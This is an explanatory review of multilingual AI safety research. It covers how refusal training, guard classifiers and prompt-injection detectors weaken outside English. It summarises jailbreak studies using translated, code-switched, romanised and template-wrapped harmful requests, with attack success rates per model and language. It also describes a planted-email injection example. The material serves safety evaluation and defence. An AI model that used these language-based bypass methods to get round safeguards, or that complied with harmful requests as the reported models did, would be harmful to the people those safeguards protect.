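# Uneven safety coverage across languages in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

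## How chatbots and agents are protected, and what changes with language

Companies that run chatbots on large language models use several defences to try to keep the models from helping with harms such as fraud, weapons and abuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers, or guard models, are separate models that label incoming and outgoing messages as safe or unsafe. An agent, meaning a model that can browse, read email or run code through software tools, also needs checks on the material it takes in and on each action before it happens. Developers have built and tested most of these defences in English. In 2023 researchers found that just translating a harmful request into a language with little digital text could get it past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4, and others have since tried to measure how much each defence weakens from one language to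 another.

### A message on its way through the system

Suppose a woman in Addis Ababa uses an assistant that has access to her inbox. She asks it in Amharic to list the bills that came this week and pay the electricity bill.

The first check can come before the main model processes anything. An input classifier labels her message, and if the label is "unsafe" it usually adds a category of harm. Meta's model card *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The card for its successor, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, keeps to the same eight. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* covers nine, with Mandarin, Japanese and Arabic but no Italian or Portuguese. Amharic is on none of these lists. (The classifiers may still work on it to some degree, since they are fine-tuned language models and some ability carries over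 from their general training. Neither company vouches for it.)

A safety classifier can support many languages but have little training data for most of them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that supports 119 languages and dialects. Chinese makes up 26.6% of its 1.19 million training samples and English 21.9%, and thirteen languages together account for about 95%. The team found so little safety data in other languages that it machine-translated its material into 15 more.

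If a harmful message reaches the main model, much depends on whether the model, having learned to refuse mostly from English examples, also refuses in Amharic. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of the 24 with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described both multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour). In October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) still described safety datasets as heavily English-centric.

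An output classifier then checks the reply. According to the Llama Guard 4 card, an input filter catches harmful requests early, while an output filter lets the model try to answer them safely and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. Developers can use both. Outside the major languages, though, there is even less data for judging replies than for judging prompts. In Qwen3Guard's training set, languages beyond the main thirteen make up about 7% of the prompts and under 3% of the replies.

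For a plain chatbot, the process ends there, but the assistant in Addis Ababa still has to open the inbox, which contains text written by strangers. Anthropic's engineers describe two layers of protection for this stage in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The first is a detector that scans files, web pages and other tool results for planted instructions, and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious. The second is a classifier that evaluates each action before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with these layers on. Anthropic published no breakdown of that result by language.

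Open injection detectors come with better documentation of the languages they cover. Meta trained the 86-million-parameter version of *Llama Prompt Guard 2* on English and non-English attacks, and recommends the 22-million-parameter version to developers who only handle English. Another detector, *prompt guard oss small*, was trained on nine languages, including Turkish, Catalan and Galician, and its developers warn that they have not established how it performs on any others. Public data are also uneven across languages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections on web pages, contains 34,457 injections in English, 1,475 in Spanish, 350 in German and 68 in Arabic. It has three web pages in Amharic but no injections in that language.

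The agent guard comes last. It is a model that decides before each tool call (here, the payment) whether the action is safe given the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, point out that the released prompts for such guards are in English, as are the benchmarks that developers use to train and test specialised guards. But the woman's request, the only part of the exchange that the guard should be able to trust, is in Amharic.

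### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The input classifier and the injection detector deal with different attackers. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection targets the user instead, by planting instructions in material the model reads so that it obeys them rather than the user. For example, an email might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the week's bills to an outside address. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls prompt injection the primary new threat to all browsing agents and notes that it can appear even in a user review.

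A safety classifier that checks for violence or fraud has nothing to flag in "forward these bills", because the instruction is not harmful in itself. For this reason, Meta's detector checks only for attempts to override earlier instructions, not for harmful content. Conversely, an injection detector can correctly pass a bluntly worded harmful request, because the request contains no override.

In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the language and can quickly try many. A prompt injection involves two languages, the user's and that of the planted text, which may differ.

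### What makes a language low-resource

The usual way to classify languages by how much data they have comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stand in for unlabelled text.

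| Class | Languages | Speakers | Data available in 2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both kinds | English, German, French |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much unlabelled text, fewer labelled sets | Turkish, Russian, Korean |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Strong web presence, too few labelled sets | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | A small number of labelled sets | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
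| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled sets | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Practically nothing | Warlpiri, Dahalo |

The number of speakers does not determine a language's class. Joshi and colleagues open by comparing two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles.

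Swahili and Amharic, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger use as their low-resource pair, are also far from the languages with the least data. About 2,400 languages, with 2 billion speakers in total, have less. A problem found in Swahili is therefore a problem in one of Africa's better-documented languages, and results for classes 0 and 1 are much harder to find. The classes are rough, too. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Slovene, an official EU language, as an example of class 0. The scheme also counts data of every kind, so a class 5 language can still have very little *safety* data.

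### Translated, mixed and romanised text

A translated attack is a harmful request that someone has put into another language, often by machine. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests machine translations with their errors left in, because a real attacker would probably not bother to correct them. Neuwinger and colleagues distinguish translation from localisation, which also adapts the details to a local setting, for example by changing a question about the British Library to one about the national library in Nairobi.

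Code-switching means mixing languages within one message, as in "Do you know a qué hora cierra la biblioteca?" Millions of bilingual people write this way with no intent to attack a system.

Romanised text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. The Hindi question "पुस्तकालय कब बंद होता है?" becomes "Pustakalay kab band hota hai?" Arabizi, a romanised form of Arabic common online, uses digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, so "good morning" can appear as "saba7 el kheir". Yong and colleagues cite work in which models that responded safely to prompts in standard Arabic script gave unsafe responses to prompts in Arabizi.

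### Measuring a defence

Four measures recur in this research, and a hypothetical example can define them. A tester sends a chatbot 100 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in English, then the same prompts in Swahili. An input classifier checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 40 |
| Missed, and the chatbot then gave an unsafe reply | 2 | 16 |
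| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 20 | 48 |
| Harmless, passed | 380 | 352 |

- Recall = harmful prompts flagged ÷ all harmful prompts. English 90/100 = 90%, Swahili 60/100 = 60%.
- False-positive rate = harmless prompts flagged ÷ all harmless prompts. English 20/400 = 5%, Swahili 48/400 = 12%.
- F1 = 2 × flagged harmful ÷ (2 × flagged harmful + wrongly flagged + missed). English 180/210 = 86%, Swahili 120/208 = 58%.
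- Attack success rate = attempts that end in an unsafe reply or action ÷ all attempts. English 2/100 = 2%, Swahili 16/100 = 16%.

Recall describes the classifier alone, while the attack success rate here describes classifier and chatbot together, and the chatbot refused most of what the classifier missed. (Researchers also report attack success without any filter, so it pays to check which one a figure refers to.)

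F1 combines both kinds of classifier error into one score, which can make comparisons between languages misleading. If the English tester used 4,000 harmless prompts instead of 400, with the same classifier and the same 5% false-positive rate, false alarms would rise from 20 to 200 and F1 would drop from 86% to 46%. Two languages' F1 scores are comparable only if their test sets have about the same mix of harmful and harmless items.

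Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, that threshold usually has to keep the false positive rate very low, often at 1%. Some developers instead report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, which needs no threshold. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. In the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Meta's first detector has an English AUC of .987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at 1% false positives. The 86-million-parameter successor has an AUC of .998 and catches 97.5%. For multilingual text the card gives only AUCs, .995 for the larger new detector and .942 for the smaller, so it doesn't show how many attacks in Hindi or Thai either would miss at a realistic threshold.

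### Two ways to fail

A defence can fail by letting harmful content through or by refusing harmless requests. The imaginary Swahili classifier does both, but real systems often make one of these errors more than the other. A bad defence can therefore look good in a study that reports only one of the two error rates. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

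Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless replies in other languages than in English. On Meta's own test of replies, recall is 69% in English and averages 43% over the seven other supported languages, while the false-positive rate falls from 11% to 3%. A lower flagging threshold might recover some of the lost recall.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often the chatbots themselves complied with harmful prompts in 60 languages and how often they refused harmless prompts built on the same sentence frames. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 0.4% of the translated harmful requests and refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, complied with 13.7% of the harmful requests and refused 4.6% of the harmless ones. The refusal rates are probably somewhat too high, because human raters judged only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts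 to be harmless.

Agent guards show the same split. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request into Amharic, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer of the attacks than it did in English. The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B missed no more attacks than in English but blocked 5 percentage points more of the harmless steps. The first guard therefore leaves the woman in Addis Ababa at greater risk of losing her money to a planted email, while the second may leave her electricity bill unpaid by blocking a harmless step.

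### Candidate causes

Researchers have put forward three explanations for weaker protection outside English, and all three could be true at once.

One problem is scarce data. Native speakers who will write harmful prompts are expensive and slow to recruit. Having a model translate harmful prompts for safety training is cheaper, but Neuwinger and colleagues note that well-aligned models tend to refuse.

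Tokenisation may also contribute to uneven coverage. A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a component called the tokeniser. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in a less familiar script or spelling may be split into many small fragments. A defence that learned its patterns from English tokens might not recognise the same meaning in those fragments.

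The third is a gap in evaluation, since developers do not fix failures that nobody has looked for. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. For 2024, they counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 on all other languages and language combinations. About half of the English-only papers from 2020 to 2024 never mention which language they studied.

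## The same harmful request in different languages

The most direct way to test whether a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in one language than in another is to send it the same requests in both. Researchers translate a list of harmful English requests, send every version to the same model and label each reply. Most use three labels: safe (usually a refusal), unsafe (the model complies) and invalid (the reply is garbled or irrelevant). Because every language gets the same requests, a higher rate of unsafe replies in Bengali cannot be due to the Bengali requests being more harmful.

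These studies repeatedly use two English lists of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 short instructions. HarmBench is more varied, and its standard set has 200 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment.

### Results from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate AdvBench into twelve languages, sent the results to GPT-4 and labelled the replies by hand. In English, GPT-4 complied with just under 1% of the requests. The 79% usually quoted for low-resource languages counts a request as a success if it got through in *any* of four languages. The rates for single languages were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. Having four tries helps an attacker a lot. If successes in the four languages were independent, these rates would combine to 84%. The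 fairest comparison for the 79% is the 11% of requests that got through in at least one of the study's four high-resource languages (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi).

Hmong and Guarani had low unsafe rates mostly because GPT-4 handled those languages poorly. About two-thirds of its replies in them were unclear. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English, and it could misread a request for a hacking script as one for the script of a play. So a low unsafe rate can mean that a model refuses well or that it barely understands the language. This ambiguity affects nearly every later study.

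Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used human translators instead. Their benchmark, MultiJail, consists of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. The team sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose from 3.6% in the high-resource languages to 10.2% in the low-resource ones, and ChatGPT's from 4.3% to 14.9%, so roughly threefold in both cases. English was below 1% for both models. (Human translation did not remove every error: Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, traces some of MultiJail's most extreme results to severe mistranslations.)

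Both studies tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Bengali. They used different requests and translation methods but found similar unsafe rates, 13.3% and 12.7%, which is some evidence that the effect was real at the time.

XSafety, the third benchmark from that year, also covers milder material. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,800 prompts on 14 safety issues, including insults, stereotypes and mental health, and had professionals check the translations into nine other widely spoken languages. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English, 13.7% in French, 14.7% in German and 37.4% in Bengali. The rate was much higher than in English even for French and German, which have plenty of data. But ChatGPT also judged most of the replies, after Google Translate had put them into English, and human annotators found 11.5% of its verdicts wrong. Errors on that scale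 could explain much of the French and German gaps if they fell mostly on translated replies, but the Bengali gap is much harder to explain this way.

### Newer models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports the same kind of test on six models in ten languages. For seven of those languages, the table gives the percentage of the 200 standard HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe reply.

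| Model | English | German | Arabic | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
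| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The four open models, from Meta and Alibaba, show the same pattern as in 2023, in some cases more strongly. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 6% of the requests in English and more than half in Bengali. The two closed models show almost no such pattern. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to between 3% and 8% of the requests in each of the ten languages. Sonnet 4 gave 12 unsafe replies in English and 3 in Bengali, which are too few to rank the languages.

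The amount of text that exists in a language explains only part of the variation among the open models. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 46.5% of the Turkish requests, even though Turkish is in Joshi and colleagues' class 4, the second-best supplied. The amount of Turkish in this model's training, and in its safety training in particular, presumably matters more. A language with plenty of text can still make up very little of a model's training data. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese made up only 0.13% of the text on which Meta trained Llama 2.

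In this study, GPT-4o labelled the replies in their original language. As a check, native speakers annotated 100 replies in each language except Swahili, for which the team had not yet found an annotator.

The 2025 study by Atil and colleagues also used AdvBench, which allows a rough comparison over time. On its 520 requests in Bengali, the GPT-4 of June 2023 gave unsafe replies to 13.3% and GPT-4o to 0.8%. The drop is large, although people judged the replies in 2023 and GPT-4o judged its own in 2025. The 2025 study did not include Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the languages in which GPT-4 had done worst.

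Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans on seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. With plainly translated MultiJail requests, only DeepSeek-V3 had an unsafe rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The sample was small because they kept only the 47 requests with the best machine translations, so 17.4% is about eight replies. English had the lowest unsafe rate for every model, but the effect of language on harmful replies was not statistically significant, though language did affect how often the models gave irrelevant replies.

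Results for the open models of 2026 are mixed. In the test by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 13.7% of the translated requests but gave no unsafe replies to the 200 English originals from HarmBench. Qwen3.5-27B complied with at most 0.5% of the requests in either set. The translated requests match the English ones less closely than in the other studies, because the team replaced the harmful words in each request with placeholders, translated the rest and then filled the gaps with new harmful terms. Some models fail more often in English, including Llama 3.3 70B in this test and 22 of the 61 configurations that Koyejo reports on.

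By 2025, translating a harmful request, with no other change, had stopped working well against several major commercial models, at least in the languages researchers tried. It still works against some open models.

### What happens when the attacker adds a template

In all of these tests, the attacker only translates the request. A more determined attacker wraps the request in a jailbreak template, a reusable text designed to make refusal less likely, which changes the results considerably.

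In 2023, Deng and colleagues put a popular English role-play template in front of each MultiJail request. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 28% in English, and from an average of 6% to 41% across the other nine languages. With the template, whether a language was high-resource or low-resource made little difference. The team guessed that the template dominates the model's decision, so the language has less influence.

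Atil and colleagues tested two newer kinds of template. One recasts the request as an expression in formal logic, and the other surrounds it with instructions and machine-optimised text that suppress refusals. These templates often reversed which languages were safer. Qwen2.5 14B gave unsafe responses to 2.0% of plain HarmBench requests in English and 35.5% in Telugu. The refusal-suppressing template raised those rates to 99.5% and 71.0%. The logic template raised Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate in English from 6.0% to 74.0% but lowered its rate in Bengali from 54.0% to 30.5%. Across the six models, English went from the safest language on plain requests to the least safe with the logic template, while Telugu went from third least safe to safest with either template.

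Atil and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' ability in each language. For an elaborate template to work, a model has to follow it and then write a long, coherent answer, and models do both better in English. In Telugu, a model may simply fail to follow the template.

The scoring reinforces this effect. Invalid replies do not count as unsafe in the published rates, but they do seem to stay in the total. Every HarmBench rate is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be if the unsafe replies were divided by all 200 requests. A garbled reply in Telugu therefore lowers the unsafe rate as a refusal would. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 200 requests, answers 120 harmfully and produces nonsense for the other 60. Its unsafe rate is 60%, but 86% of its intelligible replies are unsafe. Without the rates of invalid replies, readers cannot tell how much of Telugu's apparent safety comes from garbled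 replies.

Conversations that lead up to the harmful request over several turns give a similar result. When Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated such conversations, the average attack success rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Zulu and Xhosa also produced more gibberish, and they attribute the lower rates to bad translation rather than better protection.

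The order did not reverse for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, the two models that had looked best on plain requests. Language hardly mattered for them in the table above. With the refusal-suppressing template, however, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali. Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe replies in English, where it usually pointed out the attempt to trick it, but its unsafe rate was 44.0% in Turkish, 45.0% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Either both models' training against this sort of template was mostly in English, or they recognise it mainly in English for some other reason. A developer who tested only plain translations would have concluded that Sonnet 4 had no language gap.

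### Bypass rates in 78 languages

The studies discussed so far cover at most 60 languages, and most cover about ten. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) covers ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its "bypass rate" is the share of requests a model handled safely in English that drew an unsafe reply in translation. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

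Conditioning on a safe reply in English means counting only the requests that a model handles safely in English. This separates failures that occur only after translation from those that also occur in English, which an ordinary unsafe rate combines. If a model helps with a certain fraud in both English and Hausa, the Hausa reply is a safety problem, but translation has not bypassed a safeguard.

But conditioning counts only the requests that each model handled safely in English, so the models no longer face the same test. An invented example with two models and 100 requests, 60 blunt and 40 borderline, illustrates this.

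| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies in English | 60 blunt, 0 borderline | 60 blunt, 40 borderline |
| Unsafe replies to blunt requests in Zulu | 15 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Unsafe replies to borderline requests in Zulu | 34 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Unsafe rate in Zulu, all requests | 49% | 40% |
| Bypass rate, own list | 15/60 = 25% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Bypass rate, requests both handled safely | 15/60 = 25% | 12/60 = 20% |

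Model B is safer in both languages and on both kinds of request, yet it has the higher bypass rate when each model is scored on the requests it handled safely in English. This is because B's list includes the borderline requests, which are more likely to get unsafe replies in the other language. On the requests that both models handled safely in English, B has the lower rate. Something similar happened with real models when Migone compared three conditioning schemes that estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, although their replies were the same. Bypass rates are therefore probably not a good way to decide which chatbot is safest in Zulu.

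Bypass rates would also be above zero if models were equally safe in every language. If a model gave unsafe replies to a random 20% of harmful requests in each language, it would fail on 20% of the translated requests that it had handled safely in English, for a bypass rate of 20%. Real models are more consistent than that, but rewording a request can change the reply even within English. The natural control is a second English version of each request. Only the part of the bypass rate above the failure rate on that second version is due to language.

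Bypass risk was concentrated in certain language families, and the ten models largely agreed on which. This agreement could reflect a common weakness in safety training, or it could reflect degenerate translations, which are so broken that they hardly carry the request any more. All ten models received the same translated texts, so degenerate translations into some languages would push them all in the same direction. Migone acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The differences between models are more reliable. They were significant and remained so under every control Migone applied, and the text alone cannot explain why two models respond differently to it.

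Migone has a commercial connection to the subject, as vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data for AI. The paper has nearly the same title as the company's earlier white paper, *Global Security Blind Spots*, and covers the same numbers of models and languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports that the white paper's study drew its prompts from five public datasets, used commercial machine translation with some human checks, and had an automatic grader judge about 210,000 replies. That works out at roughly 266 prompts per model and language. The prompts covered 14 categories, including misinformation and medical advice, and the company describes some of them as merely controversial. That may be one reason the rates are so much higher than those Atil and colleagues measured for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.

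A company that sells the remedy has an interest in making the problem look large, and its earlier marketing article is less careful than the October paper. The article reports 60–90% higher odds of an unsafe reply in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones (a rise in probability from, say, 20% to about 30%), and attributes this to differences in available data. The October paper acknowledges that broken translations could produce the same ordering.

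Welo Data's public leaderboard warrants more caution, because the company chose its 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages and prioritised the languages with the largest gaps. Some of those prompts and languages will have shown large gaps partly by chance, so the leaderboard exaggerates the typical gap. The selection alone would produce something close to the leaderboard's headline finding, that every model became less safe outside English.

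### A replication on a laptop

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) designed a test that a student could repeat in about two hours on a laptop. An open translation model translated HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, Llama 3.1 8B answered them, and a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled the answers. Gaikwad began with 100 requests but dropped the 25 about copyright because they turned out to test ability rather than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

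On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other five languages were unsafe (9.3%). Most of these came from the 25 "contextual" requests, which include some accompanying material. Outside English, the unsafe rate was 12% to 24% on contextual requests and 2% to 8% on standard ones.

Zero unsafe replies out of 75 in English is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true unsafe rate of up to about 4%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 75 safe replies in a row is (1 − *p*)^75, which falls to 5% when *p* is 3.9%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives about the same answer. It puts the upper limit on an event's rate, after *n* trials without the event, at about 3/*n*, here 3/75 = 4%. The true rates being compared could therefore be 4% and 9%, a smaller gap than 0% and 9%.

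Gaikwad's significance test gives a probability of about 1 in 770 for a difference this large if the rates were equal. The test treats the 375 replies as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. A simpler test avoids this problem by comparing the replies to each request in English and in one other language. In Tagalog, the non-English language with the fewest failures, five requests were unsafe that were safe in English, and none went the other way. If language made no difference, each of the five would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five going against Tagalog would be 1 in 32. For Bengali, with eight such requests, the chance is 1 in 256. So some gap probably exists for this model.

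The size of the effect is less certain. On standard HarmBench requests to the same model, Gaikwad measured unsafe rates of 8% in Bengali and 4% in Swahili, while Atil and colleagues measured 54% and 45%. Gaikwad used only 50 of the 200 standard requests, but sampling error cannot explain differences this large. The translations and judges may differ in quality. Gaikwad's judge, Llama Guard 3 1B, is a very small classifier and may have passed many unsafe replies, since Meta does not list Bengali or Swahili as supported languages even for the larger 8B version. GPT-4o, which judged the replies for Atil and colleagues, may have been too strict. The choice of translator and judge can apparently affect the measured rate more than the choice of language.

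The 79% from 2023 and the later 9.3% are not comparable, although Gaikwad suggests that the drop fits with two more years of multilingual safety training. The 79% was for GPT-4 and allowed an attacker four languages per request, while the 9.3% is an average over single languages for a small open model. The Bengali results on AdvBench, which fell from 13.3% for GPT-4 to 0.8% for GPT-4o, are much better evidence of progress.

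### Reading a gap

A matched test, which gives a model the same requests in different languages, can show that the model's decision depends on the language, for the requests and translations tested. Atil and colleagues find that Llama 3.1 8B refuses most HarmBench requests in English but complies with half of them in Telugu, a difference that the content of the requests cannot explain.

The test does not show why the results differ between languages. Safety training may have failed to carry over, the translation may have lost the words that would have triggered a refusal, or the judge may have mislabelled the replies. With a closed model, a separate filter may also have stopped the English requests but not the others. Researchers have to look inside a model or vary its training to tell these explanations apart.

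An unsafe label is also a poor measure of how much harm a reply could do. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's replies to a role-play template in English were more detailed and technical than those they got through low-resource languages, so the template might be more useful to an attacker who reads English.

Translated requests were thought up by English speakers, so they imitate well what an outsider using Google Translate would ask. They are a poorer guide to how a model responds when someone in Lagos asks in Yoruba about a local politician or uses local slang for a drug. The rate of unsafe responses to such requests could be higher or lower.

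## Mixed-language and romanised text, and the part tokenisation plays

Researchers have also tested whether code-switched and romanised requests get past refusal training more often than plain translations do. Some suspect the tokeniser causes it when this happens.

### Eight languages in one request

In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) built a mixed-language test set, CSRT, from the 315 MultiJail requests, each of which exists in ten parallel languages. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each request and had it write a single version that switches between them. Each resulting request mixes about eight languages, and only a fifth of the tokens are English. The table gives the percentage of replies from six models that GPT-4o judged unsafe, with requests written entirely in Javanese as the low-resource comparison.

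| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 |

For every model, the unsafe rate on mixed-language requests was about double the English rate or higher. (The abstract gives the increase as 46.7%, which does not fit these figures but matches Qwen's unsafe rate on the mixed requests.) The difference between mixed requests and plain Javanese was much smaller, at five or six percentage points for most models, and Claude 3 Sonnet did better on the mixed requests. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude had been trained on these requests, since many come from a dataset that Anthropic published.

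Some of the remaining difference comes from comprehension. Llama 3 8B gave a relevant reply to 78% of the mixed requests but only 55% of the Javanese ones. Dividing each unsafe rate by the share of relevant replies roughly corrects for this. The corrected rate is higher for mixed text than for Javanese in three of the six models and lower in the other three. For Llama 3 8B, it is 52% in Javanese and 43% in mixed text.

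Yoo and colleagues then varied the mixture, generating 160,965 requests from every combination of an even number of the ten languages. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B gave more unsafe replies as the requests mixed more languages or used lower-resource ones. Mixing two languages was already a more effective attack than using one. *MrGuard* (2025), a later study of safety classifiers, combines English with only one other language because that is closer to how people write than mixing many languages.

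### English mixed with one African language

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that more natural kind of mixing in *TukaBench*. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful requests set in African contexts, on subjects such as exam fraud. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests into seven African languages and adapted the details. A language model then drafted versions that mix each language with English, which annotators also corrected. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as unsafe, refused or off-target (missing the point of the request). The table compares results for plain translations and mixed text, as percentages averaged over the African languages.

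| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, mixed | Off-target, plain | Off-target, mixed | Refused, plain | Refused, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 24 | 21 | 13 | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 76 | 83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 70 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 22 | 29 | 14 | 41 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 11 | 17 | 14 | 71 | 74 |

All five models refused mixed-language requests more often than plain translations. The English words seem to have helped the models understand what the user wanted, which mostly led them to refuse. The effect on comprehension was largest in Amharic, where GPT-4o's off-target replies fell from 44% to 27%. DeepSeek-3.2's unsafe rate hardly changed overall, but it rose by four or five percentage points in Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba and fell by more than ten in Xhosa.

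Differences of two or three points mean little here, because GPT-4.1's labels matched the majority judgement of native speakers on only 65% of replies in a check on plain prompts. Labelling error is less likely to explain the 23-point rise in Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals.

GPT-4o's unsafe rate on mixed text was five points above its rate in Javanese in CSRT, but two points below its rate for plain translation in TukaBench. The kind of mixing probably explains much of this difference. Adding English to a Yoruba request brings it closer to the text models learned to refuse on, while spreading a request over eight languages takes it further away.

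### Four versions of the same request

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared several changes of form on the same material. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, gave each one a harmless twin with the same sentence structure, and produced every pair in 18 languages and four versions:

- a plain machine translation;
- a mixed version, which stays in English except for the words that make the request harmful;
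- a version in another script, which for most of the languages means romanised text;
- a round-trip version, translated into the language, back into English and into the language again.

The languages fall into four tiers, from English and Chinese at the top to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese at the bottom. The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

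With plain translation, Llama's attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lower two. With mixed text, the rate varied less across tiers. Mixed text was less effective than plain translation against Llama in the weakest languages, with 82% compared with 100% in Yoruba and 85% compared with 97% in Zulu. It looks more effective against Aya, at 62% in both languages, while plain translation averaged about 35% across the bottom tier. This kind of mixing is also unusual, because it puts only the incriminating words into the other language and leaves the rest in clear English, and bilingual speakers have no reason to switch languages at those points.

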